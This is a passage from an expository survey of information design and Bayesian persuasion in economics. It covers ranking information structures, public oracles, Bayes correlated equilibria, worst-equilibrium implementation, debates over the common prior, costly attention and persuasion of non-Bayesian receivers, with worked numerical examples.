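Two information structures are individually sufficient for each other exactly when they lead to the same belief hierarchies. The signals β and ρ, which reveal the state only in combination, are therefore equivalent to no information. They changed the Bayes–Nash equilibria of the game with actions a, b and c, but they leave its Bayes correlated equilibria the same, because a designer who faces uninformed agents can supply β and ρ herself. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) instead excludes redundant signals from the information structure. The correlation comes from the solution concept, Bayes correlated equilibria whose recommendations leave beliefs and higher-order beliefs unchanged.

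The example also shows that pooled information is a poor guide to this ranking. Two agents with β and ρ could learn the state by talking, unlike two uninformed agents. Yet the uninformed agents' information structure is individually sufficient for the structure with β and ρ.

More information doesn't always raise payoffs in a game. It lets agents adapt their actions to more circumstances, but it also gives them more opportunities to deviate. Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025), in *Comparison of Oracles*, give an example with two banks that must raise funds today or tomorrow. Conditions are good on one day and bad on the other, and raising funds on the good day is always better. If both banks know which day is good, each earns $10 million. If only the first bank knows and the second chooses at random, the first often has the good day to itself and earns $17.5 million on average, while the second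 earns $4.5 million. Informing the second bank helps it, but reduces the banks' total profit from $22 million to $20 million.

The comparison is simpler in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives the same payoff. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2022), in *Value-based distance between information structures*, build on earlier work by Pęski to show that agent 1 does at least as well under A as under B in every zero-sum game if and only if garbling agent 1's signal in A can produce the same information structure as garbling agent 2's signal in B. The "if" direction holds because garbling her own signal can't help agent 1 and garbling her opponent's can't hurt her, so her payoff under A is at least her payoff under the garbled structure, which is at least her payoff under B. Information that exists only in the correlation between the agents' signals,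 as with β and ρ, has no value in zero-sum games.

### Public announcements by an informed source

Lagziel and colleagues compare oracles, which are sources that send public messages to agents who already have private information. An oracle observes which cell of a partition of a finite set of states contains the true state. It can send any public message, possibly at random, that depends only on that cell. One oracle dominates another if, in every game and for any messages the other might send, it can produce exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The agents' private information stays fixed.

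In the bank example, there are four equally likely states. Conditions are bad today in n1 and n2, and bad tomorrow in s1 and s2. The partitions are:

| Observer | Cells |
|---|---|
| Bank 1 | {n1, s2}, {n2, s1} |
| Bank 2 | {n1}, {s1}, {n2, s2} |
| Analyst of the central bank's statement | {n1, s1}, {n2}, {s2} |
| Market survey | {n1, n2}, {s1, s2} |

If messages can't be random, the analyst dominates the survey, even though the analyst's partition doesn't refine the survey's. The survey can either reveal which day is bad or reveal nothing. If the analyst reveals its cell, each bank can work out the state by combining that cell with its own. The analyst can also announce only whether the state is in {n1, s1} or {n2, s2}. Bank 1 then knows the state, but Bank 2 doesn't when the state is n2 or s2. The survey has no message with this effect.

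Random messages change the result. Suppose the survey announces the bad day correctly 70 percent of the time. Each bank that doesn't know the state then revises its odds by a factor of 7/3 or 3/7. To match this, each of the analyst's messages would need likelihood ratios of 7/3 or 3/7 between n1 and s2, between n2 and s1, and between n2 and s2. But the analyst can't tell n1 from s1, so the third ratio is the product of the first two. That product is 49/9, 1 or 9/49, so the analyst can't reproduce the survey's effect.

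Lagziel and colleagues prove that if the agents' meet has a single cell, as it does here, one oracle dominates another if and only if its partition refines the other's. If the meet has several cells, refinement within each cell is enough as long as the oracle's own cells don't link the meet's cells in a loop. A loop restricts the oracle's signals, because the odds they convey in one cell of the meet limit the odds they can convey in another. They have not found a complete characterization for more than two cells.

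### Predictions that hold whatever the agents know

Bergemann and Morris distinguish two uses of information design. In one, a real designer, such as a government, chooses what people learn. In the other, an economist who doesn't know what the agents know uses an imaginary designer to work out everything that could happen. The Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise under some additional information, so the economist can predict any property they all share without knowing which information the agents have. In the investment problem with ε = 0.05, for instance, neither firm can invest in more than about 63 percent of bad cases, however much or little the firms know.

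Work by Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Morris on price discrimination shows how weak such predictions can be. Suppose consumers value a product at 1, 2 or 3 in equal numbers, and it costs nothing to make. A seller who knows only this charges 2 and earns 4/3 per consumer, and consumers gain 1/3 on average. A seller with more information can charge different groups different prices. Its profit can't be below 4/3, consumers can't lose, and the two gains can't add up to more than 2, the average value of the product. The theorem is that every combination within these limits can arise from some information. One way to divide the market is:

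| Group | Share of consumers | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Second | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In each group, the seller earns the same from any price that equals some consumer's value. If it charges the lowest such price, everyone buys and consumers gain 2/3 on average. If it charges the highest, consumers gain nothing. The seller earns 4/3 in both cases. To achieve the first result, a real designer would have to know every consumer's value, and consumers would have a reason to understate theirs.

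Economists also use these methods to find the worst case, such as the highest possible variance of the average action. Suppose each person in a large economy tries to match her action to her own productivity, which is the sum of a shock common to everyone and a personal one. If she sees her productivity exactly, the average action varies only as much as the common shock. But if she sees a signal that mixes the two shocks and gives too much weight to the common one, she mistakes some of the common shock for a personal one and overreacts, as does everyone else. Bergemann and Morris report that even as the common shock becomes negligible, the variance of the average action can be as high as a quarter of the variance of the personal shocks.

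Econometricians apply the same idea to data. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) treats bids as a Bayes correlated equilibrium, so the analyst only has to assume that bidders had some minimum information.

### When the agents may play the worst equilibrium

The revelation argument shows that some equilibrium has the outcome the designer wants, but the game may have other equilibria. Merging cells preserves the equilibrium she started with, but it also removes information, which can create new equilibria.

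In the investment problem with ε = 0.05, the government's public signal recommends investment in 63 percent of bad cases. A firm that follows this recommendation alone loses money on average, so both firms staying out is also an equilibrium. To rule out that equilibrium with public signals, the government must recommend investment in fewer than 55 percent of bad cases, so that a firm would gain even by investing alone.

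Private signals can do better. Suppose the government tells both firms to stay out in 42 percent of bad cases and gives both firms the number 1 in 1 percent of good cases. In all remaining cases, it draws a number m from 1 to 10 at random and tosses a coin to decide which firm gets m and which gets m + 1.

A firm with the number 1 is so confident that the state is good that it invests even if it expects the other firm to stay out. A firm with the number 2 knows that the other has 1 or 3, with nearly equal probability. Because a firm with 1 invests, a firm with 2 has just enough reason to invest, even if a firm with 3 would stay out. The same reasoning applies to 3, then to 4, and so on up to 11. In the only equilibrium, every firm with a number invests, so both firms invest in 58 percent of bad cases. With more numbers, the government can bring this share as close as it likes to 0.575/0.975,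 or about 59 percent.

The investment game that Mathevet and colleagues studied has two identical firms. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, allow any number of agents, each of whom chooses between a low and a high action and gains more from the high one when others take it. Under their condition, sequential obedience, the designer draws an order in which to recommend the high action. Each agent, without knowing her place in the order, must strictly prefer to follow the recommendation even if she expects only the agents before her to do so. In the investment game, each firm is equally likely to be first or second, so it expects the extra 0.05 only half the time.

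Morris and colleagues assume that in some state the high action is best whatever the others do. Under this assumption, they prove that any outcome satisfying both obedience and sequential obedience can arise in the worst equilibrium, and that, apart from boundary cases, no other outcome can. Both conditions are linear, so the designer's problem is still a linear program.

In their main example, investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. A firm that invests gains 9 if the state is good and another 3 if the other firm also invests. The good and bad states are equally likely. If the designer can choose the equilibrium, the firm with the lower cost always invests, and the other invests whenever the state is good and 80 percent of the time when it is bad, for an average of 1.9 investors. But the same recommendations also allow an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests. If the designer expects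 the worst equilibrium, she can get arbitrarily close to an average of 1.5 investors, with both firms investing whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad. The firms then always act together despite their different costs, because coordination makes each more willing to invest.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, considers designers who evaluate an information structure by any continuous function of its equilibrium payoffs whose value lies between the worst and the best. He proves that recommendations are enough in every game of incomplete information only for a designer who counts on her best equilibrium. His proof uses games in which agents also need to know their roles. In the simplest, each of two agents has a target action, and chance makes one the leader and the other the follower. The leader does best by choosing her target whatever the follower does. The follower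 wants to choose his target if the leader chooses hers, and the other action if she doesn't. If the designer tells each agent only the target, neither knows who leads, and there is also an equilibrium in which both choose the wrong action. If she also reveals the roles, the only equilibrium is for both to choose their targets.

With a single state, recommendations are also enough for a designer who expects agents to play the equilibrium that is worst for her. Agents can always ignore her signals and play any equilibrium of the basic game, so no signal can guarantee her more than her lowest payoff across those equilibria. She can reach that payoff by recommending the actions played in the equilibrium that gives it.

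## Objections to the common prior and to Bayesian agents

Most of the results so far depend on four premises: agents share one prior over one space of states and noise, know how each signal works, can observe a signal for free, and update by Bayes' rule. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have disputed all four.

### Why economists assume a common prior

Economists let people differ in their tastes without asking why, but seldom let them differ in their priors. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defends treating the two differently. He argues that people consult experts about probabilities but not about tastes, and that they criticize a forecaster whose hopes color her judgment. He concludes that probabilities should depend on information, so people with different information may hold different beliefs, but people who have always had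 exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. In a model with a common prior, every difference in belief therefore comes from a difference in information.

Aumann also shows that a theorist can predict little without the common prior assumption. The table gives what the column player pays the row player in this zero-sum game.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
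| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

In this zero-sum game, the row player can guarantee herself 1 by choosing top, and the column player can hold her to 1 by choosing left. With a common prior, top and left is the only correlated equilibrium. Now suppose that each player privately receives a recommendation, which is middle or bottom for her and middle or right for him. Each believes that with probability 2/3 the recommendations lead to a payment of 9 from the other player. Both then obey, because each expects to win 3 by doing so, compared with 2 if she chose top or he chose left.

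In any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), players with different priors can have an equilibrium in which each expects almost their highest possible payoff.

This is a reason to want a common prior, but it does not show that rational people must have one. Aumann himself calls it the only element of his model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. That approach rests on Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, which allow each person any prior. Aumann suggests adding an axiom that risk-averse people with identical information never bet against each other when it is common knowledge that they are all rational. A critic can accept Savage's axioms and reject this one. Gilboa recounts that the working paper contained a further defense of the common prior, which Aumann left out of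 the published version after finding a flaw in it.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, lists him among those unconvinced by the argument that rationality requires a common prior. Hanson argues that if two people agree that chance made one of them an optimist and the other a pessimist, and that this had nothing to do with how likely good outcomes are, neither can easily defend her own prior against the other's. He concludes that two Bayesians with different priors must also disagree, to some extent, about where those priors came from. Their priors can still differ if, for example, each thinks that her own upbringing or talent made her the better judge.

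### A prior stage that may never have existed

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questions whether the common prior assumption means anything. In one interpretation of the model, the agents simply have beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the theorist builds a space of possible situations to represent them. There was never a time before the agents had signals, so a prior for that time describes nothing, and the claim that everyone shared it is equally empty. Gul objects that "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting". In the other interpretation, the prior is a real belief. Gul considers this un-Bayesian, partly because the agents must then assign probabilities to their own actions.

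Guarino describes a related problem, which is that a common prior can make a player's beliefs about others depend on her own strategy, although choosing a strategy gives her no new information. Aumann had answered in 1987 that a player learns from the information that led to her choice, not from the choice itself. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes Aumann's 1998 reply to Gul, which restates the idea that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds Aumann's defense purely formal and proposes reading the common prior as an assumption that players reason symmetrically.

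Gul's objection applies less to information design than to game theory in general. A school that announces a grading policy before the term, or a government that chooses a signal before it knows whether a project is good, acts at a real moment when nobody has seen the realization. The objection still applies to whatever the agents knew before the designer acted.

### Looking for a common prior in people's beliefs

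Even if no prior stage existed, a theorist can ask whether the agents' current beliefs could have come from a common prior. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, discuss an example of Gul's in which no common prior could have produced the agents' beliefs. The first agent knows whether the state is L or R. The second does not, and assigns L a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. In either state, the first agent considers these two values equally likely. All of this is common knowledge.

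If the agents had a common prior, the first agent's view would mean that the second agent's two cells are equally likely in each state. The cells would then carry no information about the state, so the second agent would hold the same belief after both. His beliefs of 0.4 and 0.5 are therefore inconsistent with hers.

Aumann's agreement theorem does not detect the problem, because there is no event whose probability for each agent is common knowledge and differs between them. A bet does detect it. Consider a ticket with these payoffs:

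| | Second agent's belief in L is 0.4 | Second agent's belief in L is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| State L | 0 | 0.22 |
| State R | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The first agent knows the row and thinks the columns are equally likely, so she values the ticket at 0.11 in either row. The second agent knows the column and values the ticket at 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 in the first column and at 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.12 in the second. An outsider can buy the ticket from her at 0.11, sell it to him at 0.12 and keep the difference whichever row and column occur.

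Morris proved in his 1991 doctoral thesis that, in finite models, the agents' posteriors could have come from a common prior if and only if there is no set of bets that never pays out more than it takes in, that every agent is willing to accept after every cell, and that some agent strictly prefers to not betting after some cell. He admits that he "foolishly" attached little importance to the result, which Yossi Feinberg later found independently. Arieli and colleagues distinguish this question from their own, in which the theorist knows how often each combination of first-order beliefs occurs but not what the agents believe about each other.

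Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, gives a test for a common prior that doesn't involve bets. Take the event in the top left of the table, where the state is L and the second agent's belief is 0.4. The first agent gives it probability 0.5 if the state is L and 0 otherwise. The second agent's expectation of her probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, depending on his cell. Her expectation of that number is 0.225 in both states, so further rounds don't change it. If we start with the second agent instead, his probability for the event is 0.4 or 0, and her expectation of it is 0.2 in both states. With a common prior, every order of taking expectations would converge to the event's prior probability. Here the two orders converge to 0.225 and 0.2, so the agents have no common prior. Samet also proves that if the meet has a single cell and all orders agree for every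 event, the agents have a common prior.

Bonanno and Nehring use results like these to answer Gul. For two agents, they define a common prior as the absence of any commonly known disagreement about the probability of an event or the value of a ticket. This definition refers only to beliefs the agents actually hold. They are less sure that it extends naturally to three or more agents. The disagreement must be common knowledge, not just known to several levels, because Lipman showed that a common prior restricts finitely many levels of belief very little.

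Agents' posteriors can pass a test for a common prior even if the agents started from different priors. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five possible situations. The first player's signal reveals whether the situation is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}, and the second player's reveals whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. The second player's prior gives each situation probability 1/5, while the first player's gives 1/6 to each of situations 1, 2 and 3 and 1/4 to each of 4 and 5. Before the signals, they might have bet with each other, since the first gives {1, 2, 3} probability 1/2 and the second gives it 3/5. After the signals, both hold the beliefs they would have held if both had started with 1/5 on each situation, so they behave as if they had a common prior.

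### Persuading someone with a different prior

People with different priors disagree about how evidence will change beliefs. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that, with two states, each person expects a source that is more informative in Blackwell's sense to bring the other's average belief closer to her own prior. For example, an onlooker who gives L probability 0.8 expects an agent with a prior of 0.5 to reach an average belief of 0.55 with the source of accuracy 0.7, 0.69 with a source of accuracy 0.9 and 0.8 with full revelation.

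Both people therefore expect evidence to reduce their disagreement on average, although each expects the other's belief to change more. A particular reading can still increase the disagreement. After r from the 0.7 source, the beliefs 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.63 and 0.3, so the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.33.

Different priors can give a sender a new reason to supply evidence. Suppose a sender's payoff equals the firm's belief in the good state. With a common prior of 0.5, he can't gain by supplying evidence, because the firm's belief averages 0.5 under every signal. If his own prior is 0.8 while the firm's is still 0.5, he expects full revelation to raise the firm's average belief to 0.8. If his prior is 0.2, he expects any evidence to lower the firm's belief and prefers to reveal nothing.

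Concavification still works if the sender cares only about the receiver's action. Both people see the same realization, so the receiver's posterior and the two priors determine the sender's posterior. Kartik and colleagues note that Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara used the same observation in their work on persuasion with different priors. If ν0 is the sender's prior and μ0 the receiver's, the sender replaces v̂(μ) with

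v̂(μ) × Σω μ(ω) ν0(ω)/μ0(ω)

and concavifies as before, splitting the receiver's prior. The sum adjusts for how much more or less often than the receiver he expects the realization to occur. In the example it equals 0.4 + 1.2μ for the optimistic sender, so the adjusted payoff is 0.4μ + 1.2μ², which is convex, and he reveals everything. For the pessimistic one it is 1.6μ − 1.2μ², which is concave, and he reveals nothing.

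People with a common prior also come to hold different beliefs when one has evidence the other has not seen. Kartik and colleagues apply their theorem to senders who may hold verifiable evidence and decide whether to disclose it. If hiding evidence is costly, a sender who is indifferent between hiding and disclosing it leaves the receiver, when he hides it, with a more favorable belief than his own. He expects another sender's evidence to move the receiver's belief toward his own, so he gains less from hiding, and each sender discloses more when the other does. If disclosing is costly, the indifferent sender's silence leaves the receiver with a less favorable belief than his own. He expects the other sender's evidence to correct this at no cost to him, so he discloses less. An additional sender can then leave the receiver worse off. When signals are costless and come from the rich signal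 space, adding a sender to a group of two or more never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes worse for the receiver.

### Agents who do not know how a signal works

In the rich signal space, an agent may not know which cell another agent has seen, but she knows what his cells are. Aumann argues that this follows from his definition of a state of the world and need not be assumed. A state describes everything that anyone could be uncertain about, so if one agent is unsure how another's signal divides the space, the description is incomplete and the theorist should keep splitting states until it is complete. Aumann makes the same argument for priors. Avishai Margalit and Menahem Yaari criticized this way of modeling knowledge, and Aumann (1995) answered in *Reply to Margalit and Yaari* that his later work derives the space of states and does not assume that agents know it in advance.

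Suppose an agent thinks that a source is equally likely to be good, with accuracy 0.9, or useless, with accuracy 0.5. Its overall accuracy is 0.7, so a single reading of l gives her a posterior of 0.7, just like the original source. The theorist can carry out the splitting by letting part of the noise x determine the source's quality. Two readings of l then have probability (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 in state L and (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13 in state R, which gives a posterior of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for two independent readings from a source known to have accuracy 0.7. Uncertainty about the source's quality makes its errors correlated, and a signal in this space can represent that correlation.

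The method requires the agent to have a probability for each version of the source. Two agents who share the space must also have the same probabilities, which reintroduces the common prior assumption where it is harder to defend. Lederman points out that the argument from shared information supports at most the claim that rational agents update on a common prior, not that they know what this prior is. Aumann accepts that, within his model, knowledge of the other agents' priors and partitions does not affect an agent's decision and matters only for interpreting the results.

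Agents may also continue to disagree after seeing the same long series of signals. Suppose two agents give L probability 0.5 and know that a source is either right 70 percent of the time or has its labels swapped and is wrong 70 percent of the time. One agent gives swapped labels a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.4. After thousands of readings, of which 70 percent are l, both are almost certain that either the state is L and the labels are right, or the state is R and the labels are swapped. The first agent believes L with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.6, and further readings will not bring them closer.

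A partition also cannot represent an agent who is certain of something false, because the cell she observes always contains the actual situation. Bonanno and Nehring use a more general model that allows such errors. In their example, one person wrongly believes that "Harsaniy" is the correct spelling of Harsanyi's name and that both people commonly believe this, while the other knows the correct spelling. To recover the usual results about games, they must assume that nobody is in error and that everyone commonly believes this, in addition to assuming that the agents do not agree to disagree.

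Errors about correlation can be especially harmful. Suppose the government sends the firm the same recommendation through two channels, and the firm treats them as independent. If the government recommends investment in every good case and a fraction b of bad cases, the likelihood ratio is 1/b, but the firm thinks it is 1/b². The firm invests if 1/b² is at least 1/0.55, so the government can set b as high as √0.55, or about 0.74. The firm then believes that a recommended project is good with probability 0.645, but only 57 percent of recommended projects are good.

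| Number of channels | Probability of investment | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.871 | −0.096 |
| 10 | 0.971 | −0.196 |

A firm that understood the channels could not be made worse off by listening. This firm can be, because it applies Bayes' rule correctly but to the wrong signal, and the upper limit of 0.775 set by Bayes-plausibility no longer holds.

### Attention at a price

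Agents in the basic model take in every signal that reaches them. In models of costly attention, an agent can choose any signal but pays for what she learns. The usual price is proportional to the expected reduction in her uncertainty:

C(π) = κ [H(μ0) − Σs p(s) H(μs)], where H(μ) = −Σω μ(ω) ln μ(ω).

H is the entropy of a belief, which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when the agent thinks all states are equally likely. κ is the price of attention. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2026) traces this cost in economics to a 2003 paper by Christopher Sims.

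For the investing firm with a prior of 0.5, the entropy H(μ0) is ln 2, or 0.693. Either reading from the 0.7 source lowers the entropy by 0.082, to 0.611. At κ = 0.5, the source costs 0.041, almost as much as the 0.0425 it is worth.

The firm can do better by designing its own signal. It faces the same problem as a sender, with κH(μ) added to its payoff, and solves it by concavification. At the optimum, let q1 be its belief in the good state when it invests and q0 its belief when it stays out. They satisfy

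q1/q0 = e^(0.55/κ) and (1 − q1)/(1 − q0) = e^(−1/κ),

where 0.55 and −1 are the payoffs from investing in the two states. At κ = 0.5 this gives q1 ≈ 0.905 and q0 ≈ 0.301. For these to average to 0.5, the firm must invest with probability 0.33. It invests in about 60 percent of good cases and 6 percent of bad ones.

| Signal | Expected gain from investing | Cost of attention | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
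| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 0.7 source | 0.0425 | 0.041 | 0.001 |
| Full revelation | 0.275 | 0.347 | −0.072 |
| The firm's best signal | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.043 |

Because a bad investment loses more than a good one earns, the firm uses its attention mainly to avoid bad ones and misses many good ones. If κ is above about 1.26, it uses no attention and never invests.

Blackwell's theorem still ranks signals by their value before costs, but an agent for whom attention is costly may choose the less informative of two signals. Costly attention also makes persuasion harder, because the government's best signal is worth nothing to the firm, which will not read it if reading costs anything. If reading costs 0.05, the government can recommend investment in at most 45 percent of bad cases, and the probability of investment falls from 0.775 to 0.725.

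Cheng and Kim start from the requirement that a Blackwell more informative experiment never cost less. A cost that averages a function of the posterior, as this one does, meets the requirement if and only if that function is convex, and −H is convex. They also show that a smooth cost can be checked using small changes. The cost must not change when someone relabels the realizations or splits one into two identical copies, and it must not rise when a realization occasionally turns into another regardless of the state. For example, if one l in ten from the 0.7 source turns into r, the posterior after l is still 0.7, the posterior after r rises to 0.336, and the reduction in entropy falls from 0.082 to 0.067.

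Many other costs meet this requirement, and the choice between them matters. Under the entropy cost, the cost of a source depends on what the agent already believes. With a prior of 0.9, she pays only 0.030κ for the 0.7 source instead of 0.082κ. That may be reasonable for the effort of reading a report, but a laboratory does not charge less for a test because the customer is fairly sure of the result. The cost also depends on which signals she has already seen. The signals β and ρ, which reveal the state only together, each cost nothing alone, but whichever she observes second costs 0.693κ.

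### How people update

In a famous example from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one 70 percent red and the other 30 percent red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 of them are red. With 8 reds and 4 other chips, the odds that the bag is the mostly red one are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. Edwards reported that most people answer between 0.7 and 0.8.

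Economists often describe such errors with a formula that David Grether introduced:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^α × (prior odds)^β.

A Bayesian has α = β = 1. Someone who answers 0.75 in Edwards's example has an α of about 0.32, so she reacts to the evidence much too weakly. A β below 1 means she neglects the prior. But Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler have found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, so no single α fits people's behavior across signals.

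Experiments on persuasion test updating and strategy at once. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, report that in Nguyen's earlier experiment with one sender and one receiver, receivers came to act optimally more than 90 percent of the time, although Nguyen helped them update their beliefs. In the experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, receivers' guesses changed gradually with the strength of the evidence, while a Bayesian's would jump when the posterior reaches one half. In Au and Li's experiment, receivers responded less than theory predicts. Au and Li explain this as receivers punishing a sender who offers too little information, in which case the weak response would reflect motives rather than errors in updating.

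Wu and Ye compared one sender with two. A computer drew a ball from a box with three red and seven blue balls. The receiver earned 50 for guessing the color correctly, and the first sender earned 100 if the receiver guessed red. The first sender could choose a full detector that always reported the color, no detector, or a partial one that reported "red" for every red ball and for 20 percent of blue balls. The partial detector reports "red" 44 percent of the time, and the ball is then red with probability 0.68, so a lone sender should choose it and expect 44, compared with 30 from the full detector.

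In the other treatment, a second sender earned money if the receiver guessed blue. He saw the first sender's detector and its report, then chose a detector of his own. His partial detector always reported "blue" for a blue ball and also did so for 20 percent of red ones. If the first sender uses his partial detector and it reports "red", the second should use his partial detector too. When the reports conflict, the ball is red with probability 0.06/0.20 = 0.3, so the receiver should guess blue. This leaves the first sender with 24, less than the 30 he would get from the full detector. In the only equilibrium, the first sender reveals the ball's colour.

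Lone senders behaved much as predicted, strongly preferring the partial detector, and receivers followed their reports. With two senders, receivers got more information and earned more, but the first sender still chose the partial detector more often than any other. Wu and Ye found that most of the extra information came from the second sender's detector rather than a change in the first sender's behavior. A second partial detector can add information in this way, since a receiver who responds optimally guesses right 86 percent of the time with one partial detector, 94 percent with two and always with a full one.

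In practice, the partial and full detectors paid the first sender equally well, because second senders did not always choose the best reply and receivers did not always believe them. His choice was therefore not obviously a mistake. Wu and Ye explain the data with quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but make errors and expect others to do the same. Other evidence on competition is mixed. Wu and Ye cite an experiment by Battaglini and coauthors in which several committees did not give a legislature significantly more information than one committee did.

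Errors of this kind can help a receiver. Suppose the odds that the firm invests are e^(10g), where g is its expected gain from investing. At a belief of 0.645, where g is zero, the firm now invests only half the time, so the government's old signal yields investment with probability 0.39. The government does best by raising the firm's belief to about 0.80, where the firm invests 92 percent of the time. The firm then invests with overall probability 0.57 and earns about 0.14 on average, whereas a firm that never makes mistakes earns nothing.

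### Persuading a receiver who updates incorrectly

Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang study which results about persuasion still hold when the receiver does not use Bayes' rule. They consider receivers who distort beliefs systematically, so that the belief a receiver reaches depends only on the prior and the Bayesian posterior.

The sender can then proceed almost as before. The splitting lemma still describes which correct posteriors a signal can produce and how often, because these depend on the signal, not on how the receiver updates. The sender works out what she will do at each correct posterior, given her distortion, and concavifies the resulting payoff.

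In the investment problem, suppose the firm's belief moves from 0.5 by a fixed multiple of the correct amount, stopping at 0 or 1. Let μ be the correct posterior. With a multiple of 0.8, the firm invests when 0.5 + 0.8(μ − 0.5) is at least 0.645, which requires μ to be at least 0.681. The government therefore chooses a signal that makes the correct posterior either 0 or 0.681, and the firm invests with probability 0.5/0.681.

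| Multiple of the correct change | Correct belief at which the firm invests | Probability of investment | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.742 | 0.674 | 0.101 |
| 0.8 | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.775 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.616 | 0.812 | −0.037 |

A firm that underreacts does better than a Bayesian one, because the government must give it stronger evidence. This advantage disappears if the multiple is below 0.29, because the firm would then not invest even if the signal proved the project good. A firm that overreacts loses money on average. It would do better with no information than with the government's more informative signal, so Blackwell's theorem fails for it.

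The argument that the sender needs only one cell for each action can also fail. It relied on the fact that an action that is best at two beliefs is also best at every mixture of them. With two states, an action chosen at two correct posteriors is still chosen at every mixture of them, as long as the distortion never reverses the order of two beliefs. With three or more states, a distortion can bend the line between two posteriors, so the firm might invest after each of two cells but stay out if the sender merged them. Distortions that keep straight lines straight, like the one in the table, do not cause this problem.

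Some mistakes do not fit this description. The firm that treated two copies of one recommendation as independent evidence formed a belief that depended on the number of copies, although the correct posterior is the same after one copy as after ten. A sender who faces such a firm chooses how to present the evidence as well as what evidence to provide, so he needs to know more than the distribution of posteriors.
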